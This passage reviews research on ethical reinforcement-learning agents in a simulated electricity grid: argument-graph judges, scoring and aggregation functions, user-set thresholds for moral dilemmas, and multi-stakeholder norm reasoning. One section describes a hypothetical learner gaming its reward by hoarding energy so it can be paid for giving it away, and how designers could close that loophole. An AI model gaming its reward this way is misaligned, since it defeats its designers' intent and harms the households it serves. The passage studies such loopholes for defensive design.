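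Designers can easily revise a value by adding or removing a judging agent, and they can leave the other judges' rules as they are. But the effect on behaviour depends on all the active judges together, so designers need to understand the whole set.

The experiments also tested only part of the loop in which designers watch the learners and correct them. Chaput scheduled the changes in a configuration file before each run, and each change switched an entire judge on or off. Nobody observed a learner doing something objectionable, rewrote a rule in response and checked whether the behaviour stopped. That would be a harder test, because people would have to notice the problem and find a rule that fixes it. The unusual incentives in the inclusiveness rules suggest that people could fail at either step.

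### Values chosen without stakeholders

Ubiant, an industrial partner of the project, helped make the simulation realistic, according to *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*. But the researchers defined the values and rules without consulting stakeholders.

Chaput and colleagues took the four values from earlier studies of smart grids, which had described them from the point of view of political decision-makers. For example, affordability originally meant that the grid's design should let people take part without paying too much. Since the learners act for residents, the researchers reworded it as a requirement on how each resident buys and sells. They didn't ask any residents, who might have objected to being responsible for a problem that policymakers could solve.

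Residents might also have questioned details such as the 100 Wh limit, which is the same for every building. It is 4% of the most a household can buy in one step but only about 0.05% of the school's maximum, so almost any useful purchase by the school counts as immoral. The inclusiveness rules aim at equal comfort, but some people might prefer to prioritize those with the greatest need. The 2023 article gives the example of a hospital desperately short of energy, where comfort should probably take priority over avoiding the national grid, but a simple average of the judges' scores cannot make that exception.

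Chaput argues that in a real deployment, a wider group that includes users, philosophers and energy experts should discuss such choices. He also proposes field experiments to check whether people approve of what the learners do. One option is a comparative moral Turing test, in which an evaluator reads descriptions of actions by a person and by a machine and says whether one seems less moral. The machine passes if evaluators don't pick it as less moral significantly more often than they pick the person. The result would not depend on the judges' rules, as the scores in the simulation do.

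## Judges that weigh arguments for and against an action

A household that consumes more than its neighbours may have a good excuse, such as having gone short of energy for several hours. The logic-based judges can allow for an excuse only if a designer has written it into the relevant rule's conditions. *AJAR* (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning), a 2023 conference paper by Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc, proposes judges that keep criticisms and excuses as separate arguments, along with a record of which arguments undermine which. Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes the framework in more detail and reports experiments in the same simulated electricity grid, with judges for the same four values.

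### Argument graphs

The judges rely on abstract argumentation, a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. An argument graph is a set of arguments and the attacks between them. One argument attacks another if accepting the first makes it hard to accept the second. For instance, "There are clouds today" attacks "The weather is nice". The theory is abstract because it uses only the pattern of attacks, not the arguments' content.

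Chaput gives an example with three arguments about a learner's energy consumption:

- "Moderation": the learner did not consume too much.
- "Above average": the learner consumed more than the average of all the learners.
- "Shortage": the learner had been in short supply for several steps.

"Above average" attacks "Moderation", and "Shortage" attacks "Above average". This means that "Shortage" defends "Moderation", because it attacks the only argument against it.

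The judge looks for a set of arguments that it can accept together. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A complete set is conflict-free and contains exactly the arguments that it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

The judge starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In the example, nothing attacks "Shortage", so the judge accepts it and rejects "Above average". That leaves "Moderation" with no attacker, so the judge accepts it too. The grounded extension is {"Shortage", "Moderation"}, and the learner did not consume too much.

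If the learner had not been short of energy, "Shortage" would not apply and nothing would attack "Above average". The judge would then accept "Above average" and reject "Moderation", so the grounded extension would be {"Above average"}.

Researchers have defined other kinds of extension and do not agree on which is best. Chaput chose the grounded extension because every graph has exactly one, so the judge never has to choose between several sets. It is also quick to compute, in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. Speed matters because each judge repeats the calculation for every learner at every step, which comes to four million calculations with 100 learners, four judges and 10,000 steps.

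The grounded extension can leave disagreements unresolved. Suppose "The household wasted energy" and "The household needed the energy" attack each other, and nothing else attacks either. The judge has no starting point for settling the dispute, so it accepts neither argument, and the dispute has no effect on the score. Alcaraz warns that cycles of attacks can cause unwanted results and recommends preferred extensions for such graphs instead. This example would have two preferred extensions, one for each side, and the designer would have to decide what the judge does with them.

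### From a situation to a score

ethicsai's *Argumentation-based reward functions*, a guide to the project's software, explains how a designer builds a judge. Each argument gets a name and a condition that determines when it applies, such as comfort above 90%. The designer marks it as a pro (the action was moral with regard to the judge's value), a con (the action was immoral) or neutral. Neutral arguments don't count for or against the action themselves, but they can attack arguments that do. The designer then lists the attacks and chooses a function for computing the score.

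At each step of the simulation, the system goes through the following process for each learner:

1. Each judge drops the arguments that do not apply to the situation, along with their attacks.
2. It computes the grounded extension of what remains.
3. It counts the pros and cons in the grounded extension.
4. It converts these counts into a score.
5. The system combines the judges' scores into one reward.

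The thesis appendix *Argumentation graphs* gives an example in which the affordability judge evaluates a household that has bought a lot of energy and reached a very good level of comfort. The household's trading gains still exceed its losses, and it hasn't over-consumed from the local grid.

The judge first drops the arguments that are false in this situation, including "Not buy energy" and three arguments about over-consuming by 10%, 20% and 30%. Several "Buy energy" arguments do apply, but the judge rejects them because "Good comfort" and "Positive payoff" attack them and no remaining argument attacks those two. One of the rejected arguments had attacked "Bias", which the judge can now accept. The grounded extension contains "Average comfort", "Good comfort", "Positive payoff" and "Bias". It includes two of the full graph's three pros and no cons.

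In the graph, heavy buying is acceptable if it makes the residents comfortable or if the household still makes a profit. But if the household over-consumes, the over-consumption arguments attack "Good comfort", so comfort no longer excuses the purchase. Similarly, "Bad comfort" attacks "Positive payoff", so profit doesn't excuse the purchase if the residents are uncomfortable.

The argument-based judge scores affordability more sensibly than the logic-based judge, which gave credit only for selling energy. Its argument graph lists "Not buy energy" as a pro, so a household can also get credit for spending nothing. The improvement comes partly from better content, not just the new format, since a designer could have written a similar rule for the logic-based judge.

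The security of supply judge is meant to assess comfort, but the designers also had to include comfort in the affordability graph because an argument in one judge's graph can't attack an argument in another's. Value-based argumentation, an older approach by Trevor Bench-Capon, puts all the arguments into one graph and ranks the values, so that an argument from a preferred value can prevail over others. Chaput kept the graphs separate so that designers can add or remove a value without working out how its arguments interact with the others. But an exception then has to appear in every graph it should affect. For example, designers would have to add an exception to both the sustainability and affordability graphs to let a hospital in desperate need buy from the national grid.

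### Scoring functions

A judge can turn the counts into a number in many reasonable ways. In the table below, p and c are the numbers of pros and cons in the grounded extension, and P and C are the numbers in the full graph. The last column uses the counts from the affordability example.

| Function | Formula | 2 of 4 pros, 1 of 4 cons | 2 of 4 pros, 2 of 4 cons | 2 of 3 pros, no cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
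| simple | p ÷ (p + c), or 0.5 if both are zero | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| diff | p/P − c/C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5 × p/P − 0.5 × c/C | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| offset | (1 + p) ÷ (1 + c), but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "simple" function is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish between good actions, since three pros and four pros both give 1 when there are no cons. The "diff" function avoids this by comparing the pros in the grounded extension with all the pros in the graph, so a learner that did well but could have done better gets less than 1. However, if some arguments never apply together, no action can reach the top score.

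Chaput describes "grad" as similar to "diff" but confined to the range from 0 to 1. For any graph with both pros and cons, grad is exactly (1 + diff) ÷ 2. The two functions always rank actions in the same order, and an action also can't get the top score from "grad" if its pros can't all apply at once.

The "offset" function adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. It is the most lenient of the four because it gives full reward whenever there are at least as many pros as cons. An action with four pros and four cons gets the same reward as one with four pros and no cons, so the learner has no incentive to remove the cons.

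The thesis also includes a function called "ratio", which divides p² − c² by the largest number of pros and cons that the judge has accepted at once so far. ethicsai's *Source code for ajar.judgment* has the same formula. The score can exceed 1. If the judge accepts three pros and no cons, and three is the largest number so far, the score is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. If the largest number later rises to six, the same three pros score 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. Chaput acknowledges that the meaning of a reward can change in this way during a run.

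### Combining the judges' scores

The logic-based experiments always averaged the judges' scores. For AJAR, Chaput also tried taking the lowest score, and drawing one score at random with lower scores more likely to be picked. If three judges give a learner 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the lowest score is 0.1.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.1 |
| Weighted random draw | 0.1 with probability 0.75, 0.8 with probability 0.17, 0.9 with probability 0.08 |

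Averaging the scores lets a learner make up for a very bad score on one value with good scores on others. Taking the minimum prevents this, because the learner can raise its reward only by improving on whichever value currently scores lowest. Chaput based the minimum on the principle of choosing the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral, which the literature associates with Aristotle.

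But the minimum can stay the same even when other scores change. If a designer's mistake in one graph makes it impossible to score more than 0.2 on that value, and the other scores are higher, the reward will be 0.2 whatever the learner does about the other values, so it can't learn to improve on them. A similar problem can occur without a mistake. In the earlier example of a household deciding whether to sell 200 Wh, the inclusiveness judge gives both actions 0.5 and no judge gives less. The minimum is therefore 0.5 either way, even though the affordability and sustainability judges score the two actions differently.

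Chaput designed the weighted random draw as a remedy. The probability of drawing a judge's score f is (1 − f) divided by the sum of (1 − f) over all the judges. For scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.2, gives the probabilities in the table. The learner usually gets its lowest score but sometimes gets another, so it receives at least some feedback on every value.

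However, this feedback can penalize improvement. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the expected reward is 0.28. If the learner improves the middle score from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected reward falls to 0.25, because the system now draws that score less often and the 0.1 more often. In general, raising a score increases the expected reward only while that score is below (1 + E) ÷ 2, where E is the current expected reward. Here the limit is about 0.64. Raising the lowest score always increases the expected reward, so the draw does encourage the learner to improve its weakest value. But if that value is stuck at a low score, which is the situation the draw was meant to fix, the draw discourages the learner from improving the others beyond a moderate level.

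In his later account of AJAR, Alcaraz also combines the reward for the learner's ordinary task with the judges' scores. If these are averaged, success at the task can make up for immoral conduct. Alcaraz considers the choice of how to combine them somewhat arbitrary, and notes that such trade-offs are common in ethics but usually out of place where norms are obligations. He also points out that there is only one judge for each value, so people who understand the same value differently cannot challenge each other's views.

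Chaput suggests that the judges could negotiate over the reward instead of using a fixed formula. A judge whose value the learner keeps neglecting might persuade the others to give it more weight for a time. Alternatively, a higher-level judge could consider the learner's history and give only a small reward for an action that was good but could have been better. Neither idea was part of the experiments.

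### Results in the electricity grid

Chaput varied the scoring function, how scores were combined, the grid size, the consumption pattern and, as before, which judges were active at each stage. Each scenario ran ten times with the Q-SOM and Q-DSOM algorithms.

The learners scored above 0.9 in every setting. The same judges scored Q-DSOM and Q-SOM. Q-DSOM did better in most of the experiments, and the overall difference was statistically highly significant (p < 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶). The "offset", "grad" and "simple" functions gave slightly higher scores than the other two.

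These are good results for a first test, and they show that learners can train on rewards from argument graphs as well as from logical rules. Chaput also suggests that AJAR gives learners more informative feedback than the logic-based judges do. That may be true, but the scores can't establish it because each type of judge calculates rewards differently.

The same problem affects comparisons between scoring functions. A learner with 2 of 4 pros and 1 of 4 cons scores 0.25 under "diff" and 1 under "offset". The formulas also make "grad" higher than "diff" whenever "diff" is below 1, so a "diff" score of 0.90 corresponds to a "grad" score of 0.95. Under "ratio", a score of 0.9 might be far from the best possible. The method of combining scores matters too, because the minimum can never be higher than the average.

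To find out which kind of judge works best, researchers would need to compare them on the simulator's own measures, such as equality of comfort. Chaput presents the experiments as a proof of concept and didn't set out to find the best-performing method.

### A learner that hoards energy

Argument graphs may be most useful when a learner finds an unintended way to earn rewards. Chaput gives a fictional example in which a learner hoards energy at one step to give away at the next, and is rewarded for its generosity.

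Suppose an inclusiveness judge uses the "simple" function and has only one relevant argument, a pro called "Gave energy". The learner scores 0.5 when it stores energy, because no pro or con applies, and 1 when it gives the energy away. If it alternates between the two, it averages 0.75 per step, compared with 0.5 for a household that does neither.

The designers can add an argument called "Hoarded", which applies if the learner stored a lot of energy at the previous step, and which attacks "Gave energy". When a hoarder then gives its energy away, the judge accepts "Hoarded" and rejects "Gave energy". If "Hoarded" is neutral, there are no pros or cons left and the score is 0.5, so the learner no longer gains by hoarding. If the designers mark it as a con, the score is 0 and the learner averages 0.25, which makes hoarding worse than doing nothing. The designers don't have to change the original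 argument in either case, and generous households that haven't hoarded still score 1.

The new argument might be too strict, because a household that stores energy when there is plenty and gives it away when others are short is using its battery well. Designers could add another argument, "Energy was plentiful", which applies if there was a surplus when the household stored the energy. This argument attacks "Hoarded" and so defends "Gave energy", which brings the score back to 1.

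The designers first have to notice the hoarding. Without arguments, they might see rewards alternate between low and high and not know why, whereas a judge that uses arguments lets them check which ones it accepted at each step. According to ethicsai's *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, which documents the judges' code, each judge counts how often it has accepted each argument and records which ones it accepted at the latest step. The counts don't show the order of events, so the designers would have to save the record from every step to detect the hoarding. They would also need to add an argument about storing energy to the graph, though it could be a neutral one that attacks nothing and is used only for monitoring.

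In the version Chaput describes, the judges' data cover only the current action and its consequences, so the "Hoarded" argument would require a longer record. If the argument checked only the previous step, a learner could get around it by waiting an extra step before giving the energy away. The designers would have to notice this too and extend the condition. Argument graphs make a known loophole easy to close, but the learner may still find another. None of the experiments tested whether people could find and fix such behaviour.

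### Thresholds that hide improvement

An argument either applies or doesn't, so the judge can miss improvements in behaviour. The logic-based judges had the same problem because they used single limits. An argument graph can reduce the problem by including several arguments with different thresholds. Chaput's example has separate arguments for consuming 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average. A learner that consumes 27% more triggers the arguments for 10% and 20%, but not the one for 30%.

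How much this helps depends on the scoring function. Suppose a graph's only cons are these three arguments, nothing attacks them, and none of its pros apply.

| Consumption above average | Cons | simple | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 27% | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 21% | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 12% | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 9% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With "grad" or "offset", the score of a learner that cuts its excess from 35% to 12% improves twice, though it does not change between 27% and 21%. With "simple", the score stays at 0 until the excess falls below 10%, because any number of cons without a pro gives 0. Until then, the extra levels a designer added to guide the learner would have no benefit.

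More levels would give finer feedback but also a larger graph, which is harder to read and check. Chaput suggests using weighted argument graphs instead, in which an attack can weaken an argument without eliminating it. A learner could then receive partial credit for an action that was good but not good enough. Some goals, such as balancing production and consumption, may be easier to express as formulas. Chaput says the framework could be extended to combine such formulas with the judges' scores, although the current version doesn't do so.

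### Access to everyone's data

The AJAR judges need more information than the logic-based ones. Chaput gave them the full state of the simulation, including every learner's observations and actions, so they can compare a household with the average, the median or the lowest quarter.

The judges are separate from the learners and work as a kind of central controller, so residents can't see their neighbours' data. But residents would have to trust whoever runs the judges, because hourly electricity use can reveal when people are at home. Chaput expects that some residents won't want to share their data. Arguments about past behaviour, such as "Hoarded", would increase the privacy risk because the judges would need to keep records of what each household did.

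Designers could limit the judges to what each learner observes, but the judges would then lose many of the arguments that compare households. The software already calculates some summaries in advance, such as the average comfort and the gap between the highest and lowest comfort, to make the graphs simpler to design. As a possible compromise, a system could give the judges only these summaries and the data of the household under judgment. Some component would still have to collect everyone's data to calculate the summaries, but the judges would see much less. Chaput leaves open how best to balance accuracy and privacy.

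### Whether non-experts can read the graphs

In slides for a seminar, Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, lists easier communication with regulators, domain experts and users among AJAR's advantages. The idea is that people can see the arguments as points and the attacks as arrows, without having to read code. They could also look up why a learner got a particular reward. If the judge accepted both "Hoarded" and "Gave a lot of energy", for example, they would understand why an apparently generous action earned little. (This assumes that the designers made "Hoarded" attack a different argument or only some of the arguments about giving; otherwise the record would show only "Hoarded".)

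A reader can't predict a reward from the graph alone. An argument can apply to the situation and still have no effect because the judge rejects it, as with "Buy energy" in the affordability example. Names such as "Bias" mean little without an explanation. The graph also leaves out the scoring function and the method of combining scores. For example, a reader who sees four pros and four cons might reasonably expect a middling score, but "offset" would give 1.

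The project's visual tool, Argumentation Reward Designer, produces the code for a graph that a user draws. But anyone editing a graph must also choose an exact condition for each argument, such as comfort above 0.9, and this requires some knowledge of the simulator's data.

Alcaraz describes the judges' symbols as understandable to non-experts, but nobody has tested this claim. Elsewhere in his thesis, he says that non-experts find formal methods for argumentative dialogue hard to grasp, and suggests that language models could conduct such dialogues in ordinary language while keeping a formal record for checking. A simple experiment could test the claim by showing residents a graph and a description of what a household did, then asking them which arguments the judge would accept and whether a given change in behaviour would raise the reward. Researchers could ask a second group the same questions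 using the equivalent logical rules and compare the answers.

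## Giving the learner one score per value and letting users settle conflicts

Averaging the judges' scores or taking their minimum hides conflicts between moral values from the learner. For example, a learner with a single Q-value of 0.5 for each of three actions might as well pick one at random. If it had learned a separate Q-value for each of two moral values, it might have found [0.5, 0.5] for the first action, [1, 0] for the second and [0, 1] for the third. Choosing among these is a moral decision, and Chaput argues in the thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* that the learner's user should make it.

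*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) presents a slightly revised version of the chapter's method, called QSOM-MORL. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. Here the objectives are the four moral values from the electricity grid. The argument-based judges score each action as before, but the system passes their scores to the learner without combining them.

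Many multi-objective methods require the user to give each objective a weight. Chaput and colleagues object that people can't easily tell what behaviour a set of weights will produce. Preferences also depend on the situation, and the user would have to foresee every case where they change. For example, someone who can't stand the cold may put comfort before ecology only in winter. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* adds that weights assume a numerical exchange rate between moral values. With QSOM-MORL, the user instead chooses between actions, and only when a conflict comes up.

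### Learning which actions to offer

The learner needs good options before it can offer a choice, so training starts with a practice phase. Five learners explore the simulator, each with an "exploration profile", a list of weights that guides its search. One profile weights the four values equally. Each of the others gives one value a weight of 0.9 and the remaining three about 0.033 each. The learners use these weights only to find actions, not to choose between them later.

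Each learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of state s, action a and moral value k:

Q(s, a, k) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, k) + α · [ r(k) + γ · Q(s′, a\*, k) ]

This is the ordinary Q-learning update, applied to one moral value at a time. The reward r(k) comes from the judge for value k, and a\* is the action in the next state with the highest sum of Q-values, weighted by the profile.

As before, the learner makes small random changes to its actions, but it now keeps those that raise the weighted sum. Suppose a change leaves the reward for the profile's main value at 0.8 and raises the other three from 0.3 to 0.4. Ignoring future rewards, the sum rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the learner keeps the change. If the other values had zero weight, it would have missed this improvement.

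An action that the learner has tried only once may look good by luck, and a user shouldn't have to choose between that action and one with a reliable estimate. The learner therefore always picks the action it has tried least often in the current state. With this rule, the number of tries per action within a state had an average standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 2.4 when Chaput picked actions at random.

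### When a situation counts as a dilemma

After the practice phase, each new learner receives all five profiles. With nine actions per profile, it has 45 candidates in every situation.

Chaput first tried to define a dilemma in terms of regret. One action dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. The actions that no other action dominates form the Pareto front. If the front contains several actions, choosing any of them means doing worse on some value than another choice would have done, which could count as a dilemma. But under this definition, every situation in the first experiments was a dilemma. For example, an action with Q-values of [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9] doesn't dominate one with [0.900001, 0, 0, 0], although hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the first.

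The final definition relies on thresholds set by the user. Raw Q-values are hard to interpret because they grow with training, so the learner also calculates the Q-value each action would have if every reward had been 1. A Q-value of 6 is good if this maximum is 7 and mediocre if it is 11. An action is acceptable if, for every value k,

Q(s, a, k) ÷ Qmax(s, a, k) ≥ ζ(k)

where ζ(k) is the user's threshold for that value, between 0 and 1. If at least one action is acceptable, the learner takes the acceptable action with the highest total Q-value. If none is, the situation is a dilemma. The 2023 paper also lets users state alternatives, such as at least 60% for both ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and only 50% for well-being.

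A "dilemma" here is a failure to meet the user's expectations, whether or not the values conflict. The judges in the experiment used the "simple" scoring function, which returns 0.5 when no argument counts for or against an action. A user who demands 60% on a value could therefore face a dilemma merely because that value is never at stake.

The ratio also includes future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum Q-value approaches 10. An action that scores 0 now but leads to a perfect score at every later step has a Q-value of 9, which passes a threshold of 80%. The thresholds limit how poorly the agent satisfies a value over time, but they can let through an action that fails it completely in the present hour.

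### Two users in the same situation

Chaput's (2025) talk *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* ("Learning decisions aligned with human values") gives Q-values for three actions and a sample set of thresholds. The table below includes two invented users. Anna, who has the sample thresholds, cares most about inclusiveness, and Ben cares most about security of supply. The maximum Q-value is assumed to be 5 throughout.

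| | Security of supply | Inclusiveness | Environmental sustainability | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) | 3.5 (70%) | 3 (60%) |
| Action 2 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 3.5 (70%) | 3 (60%) |
| Action 3 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) | 2.5 (50%) | 3 (60%) |
| Anna's thresholds | 50% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Ben's thresholds | 80% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Action 1 meets all of Anna's thresholds, so her learner carries it out without asking. None of the actions meets all of Ben's. Action 1 provides too little security of supply, action 3 falls short on sustainability, and action 2 fails on two values. Ben's learner drops action 2, which action 1 dominates, and asks him to choose between the other two. He picks action 3.

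Actions 1 and 3 both total 13.5, so a learner that averaged the values would treat them as equally good. If Anna raised her inclusiveness threshold to 85%, she would face a dilemma too, and might settle it by choosing action 1.

### Contexts

Ben won't want to answer the same question every evening, so his learner should reuse his answer in similar situations. But "similar" is hard to define. Chaput first grouped situations that all five profiles assigned to the same states. This produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, far too many to ask about. An algorithm that clustered the dilemmas also produced too many groups. Distance is a poor measure of similarity, because a user may see no difference between 2:00 and 2:01 but care a lot about comfort falling from 50% to 49%.

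In the final version, users define the groups themselves. A context is a lower bound b and an upper bound B for each of the learner's eleven observations, and it covers a situation o if

b(k) ≤ o(k) ≤ B(k) for every observation k.

When a new dilemma arises, the user chooses an action and uses sliders to set the bounds within which it applies. Ben might choose action 3, restrict the hour to between 18:00 and 23:00, and leave most of the other sliders at their full range. His learner then carries out action 3 whenever it meets a dilemma within those bounds.

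This loses a guarantee that the first method had. If all five profiles class two situations as the same states, the learner has the same options with the same Q-values in both. But a context drawn by hand can cover many different states, and the learner repeats Ben's choice from one state in the others without checking whether some alternative there is better on every value.

### 42 questions in 10,000 steps

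Chaput and colleagues tested the practice phase and the interaction with a user separately. The five exploring learners practised alongside 26 ordinary ones, one for each building in the small grid.

To test whether the practice phase had found a good range of actions, Chaput and colleagues generated 20 random sets of weights and had a learner follow each for 10,000 steps. Every learner scored nearly 1 on at least one value, but there were trade-offs. For example, one learner scored about 0.8 on both well-being and affordability but only about 0.4 on equity (the paper's name for inclusiveness). All 20 scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. The hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the learners covered, was 0.103 out of 1. It could hardly have exceeded 0.2 with sustainability scores that low, which accounts for much of the result.

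For the second test, Chaput acted as the user of a single learner for 10,000 steps, or nearly 14 months of simulated time, and every step presented a dilemma. He answered 42 questions, and the learner settled the other 9,958 dilemmas using the contexts he had defined. The first context covered only the unusual opening step, but the second covered about 400 dilemmas and the third about 800. The questions were frequent for about 50 steps, or two simulated days, and sporadic after that.

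Each question offered the user a manageable number of actions, from two to seven with an average of four. Removing dominated actions cut the 45 candidates to 16 on average, and the learner then removed any action whose six quantities were all within 3% of another's. But the user also had to consider up to 22 bounds per question, or 924 over the whole run.

Chaput concedes that the thresholds may have been too high, and calls the run a kind of worst case for the number of questions. That also means the test never showed the learner telling dilemmas apart from ordinary situations. If sustainability was as hard to satisfy here as in the test with random weights, even a modest threshold for it would have made almost every step a dilemma.

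The number 42 also depends more on the user than on the algorithm. Someone who left every slider at its full range would answer only one question. A low count is therefore good only if the user approves of what the learner does afterwards, which the experiment didn't measure. Chaput could have reviewed a sample of the 9,958 automatic decisions and counted how many he would have made differently.

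### Simulated preferences and real users

An author of the method is an unusually well-informed user. Chaput proposed three simulated users with fixed rules as a substitute for a panel. The "flexible ecologist" puts sustainability first as long as comfort stays above a threshold. The "activist ecologist" puts comfort first as long as sustainability stays above a threshold, and the third user prefers affordability by day and comfort at night. Chaput hypothesized that a system that learns these preferences correctly will also behave appropriately with real people. The chapter reports no results for the simulated users, and good results would have been weak evidence for that hypothesis. Simulated users know their thresholds and never contradict themselves or get tired of answering, and real people are most likely to differ from them in these ways.

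The best evidence on real users comes from a questionnaire that Chaput described in the 2025 talk. Respondents set their thresholds and then worked through four situations in a mock version of the system. They found it hard to choose the numbers without a context, and one suggested that the system should infer them from people's choices. Asked about the system's classification of the situations, most preferred to have them treated as dilemmas (75 favourable answers and 17 unfavourable). One unfavourable answer was "I'd rather it were automated. I have other things to do!" This is reasonable evidence that many people want a say, at least when answering takes a few minutes, but it doesn't show that they would put up with dozens of questions at home.

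Respondents also wanted to edit the proposed actions, which is hard to allow because a Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the learner will continue in a certain way afterwards. If a user changes an action, or later chooses actions that the profile would not have chosen, the displayed Q-values no longer describe what will happen.

Other recent methods avoid asking for thresholds. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate objective for each human teacher from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, then finds a set of policies that trade these objectives off against each other. Its experiments include feedback from real people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses comparisons, and aims to learn both the values and how different people prioritise them. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective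 Robot Navigation* (2026), users tell a robot in ordinary language how to move around them, and the system translates this into readable rules and then into weights. Ordinary language would suit Chaput's respondents better than sliders. However, inferred preferences can be wrong because people's choices don't always reflect what they value, and Chaput remarks in the talk that we often lie to ourselves about ethics.

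### Changing rules and preferences

QSOM-MORL loses some of the flexibility that separate judges were meant to provide. The earlier learners kept learning, so designers could add a judge during a run. QSOM-MORL's learners stop updating their actions and Q-values after the practice phase, because users can only compare options fairly if the learner has tried them equally often. If designers then revise a judge's rules, the learner keeps offering options based on the old rules. Chaput suggests repeating the practice phase regularly, or letting learners update during use and showing users how uncertain each estimate is.

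Users can change their minds more easily, since the system only has to replace a stored action or move a bound. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) study a more general version of this problem. They describe a preference by a utility function, which converts the scores for all objectives into one measure of satisfaction and can include thresholds. The learner is given a series of these functions and uses each one to strengthen or weaken connections in its neural network, so that it can reuse what it has learned for similar preferences.

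The researchers tested this on four standard benchmarks with randomly generated preferences. In one, a maze of four rooms, the learner trained on 20 preferences in turn and then reached an average satisfaction of 0.77 on 100 generated test preferences, compared with 0.51 for the same algorithm without the new method. The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks. On the fourth, both versions got stuck in behaviour they had learned early and scored 0.27. The method helps a learner follow a changed preference but not discover it, and somebody still has to supply the current utility function, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out.

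### How far users can override a value

Users set the thresholds because Chaput and colleagues regard people as the source of ethics in the system. Chaput considers it safer to set thresholds too high than too low, because high ones only cause extra questions, while low ones let the learner act without asking, perhaps against the user's wishes. He also worries that users who know what the learner can achieve may lower their expectations to match.

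Setting a value's threshold to 0% removes that value from the test of acceptability. Chaput advises against this, saying that the learner would then ignore the value completely. Strictly, the value would still have a little influence, because the learner picks the acceptable action with the highest total across all values.

A user can override a value more thoroughly by setting high thresholds. Demanding 100% on every value best protects Ben from unwanted decisions, but it gives the other households the least protection from him, because nearly every situation becomes a dilemma. He can then choose action 3 once, define a context that covers all situations, and have his learner repeat it day and night, regardless of the effect on his neighbours.

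This matters more for some values than for others. If Ben neglects affordability, he bears the consequences himself, but inclusiveness and sustainability mainly protect other people. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) acknowledge that a user's preferences can be incompatible with norms the agent ought to follow. They classify QSOM-MORL as user-centred, but not as a method that makes agents comply with norms or take other agents into account.

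Designers or a regulator could set minimum thresholds for the values that protect others, but in the current method a threshold only determines when the learner asks the user. Ben's preferred action falls below his own threshold for sustainability, and he can still choose it. A binding minimum would have to remove actions that fall below it before he sees the list, and the designers would have to decide what the learner does when no actions are left.

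## Representing several stakeholders inside the judge: the autonomous taxi

Binding norms can leave the learner with no actions, and the people affected may disagree about whether a norm applies in a given case. Alcaraz addresses both problems with π-NoCCHIO, a system he tested on a simulated autonomous taxi. The learner keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, so at least one always remains. The judge decides whether each norm applies by combining arguments from several stakeholders.

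The name refers to Pinocchio, the wooden puppet whose conscience is Jiminy Cricket. In the name, π is the usual symbol for a policy, and "No" stands for "normative". Alcaraz took the argument graphs from AJAR, the stakeholders from an advisor called Jiminy, and the learner from work by the computer scientist Emery Neufeld.

### Stakeholders as sets of rules

People can't take part in every decision a device makes, especially when the device has less than a second to decide. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed representing each stakeholder with an "avatar", a program that holds the stakeholder's norms and constructs arguments from them.

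Their example is a smart home whose sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It has three stakeholders:

- The family's norms require the house to alert the parents to bad behaviour, and not to alert the police once the parents know.
- The manufacturer's norms require it to treat customers well, which includes not reporting them to the police unless the law demands it.
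- The law's norms class the smoking as illegal and require the house to alert the police to anything illegal.

The teenager, a family member, adds that the legal norm doesn't cover medical use. An observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument. That leaves the law's argument for calling the police against the family's and the manufacturer's arguments for not calling them. The advisor finds two preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments it can accept together and defend. One contains the law's argument, and the other contains the family's and the manufacturer's.

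Liao and colleagues reject majority voting, under which the house would not call the police. Their advisor instead ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality first and responsibility second. Under one of the two rules they consider, a set of arguments wins if, for every value behind the other set, it has a value that ranks at least as high. Legality is behind the law's set and ranks highest, so the house calls the police. If responsibility ranked above legality, the same rule would favour the family's set and the house would not call the police.

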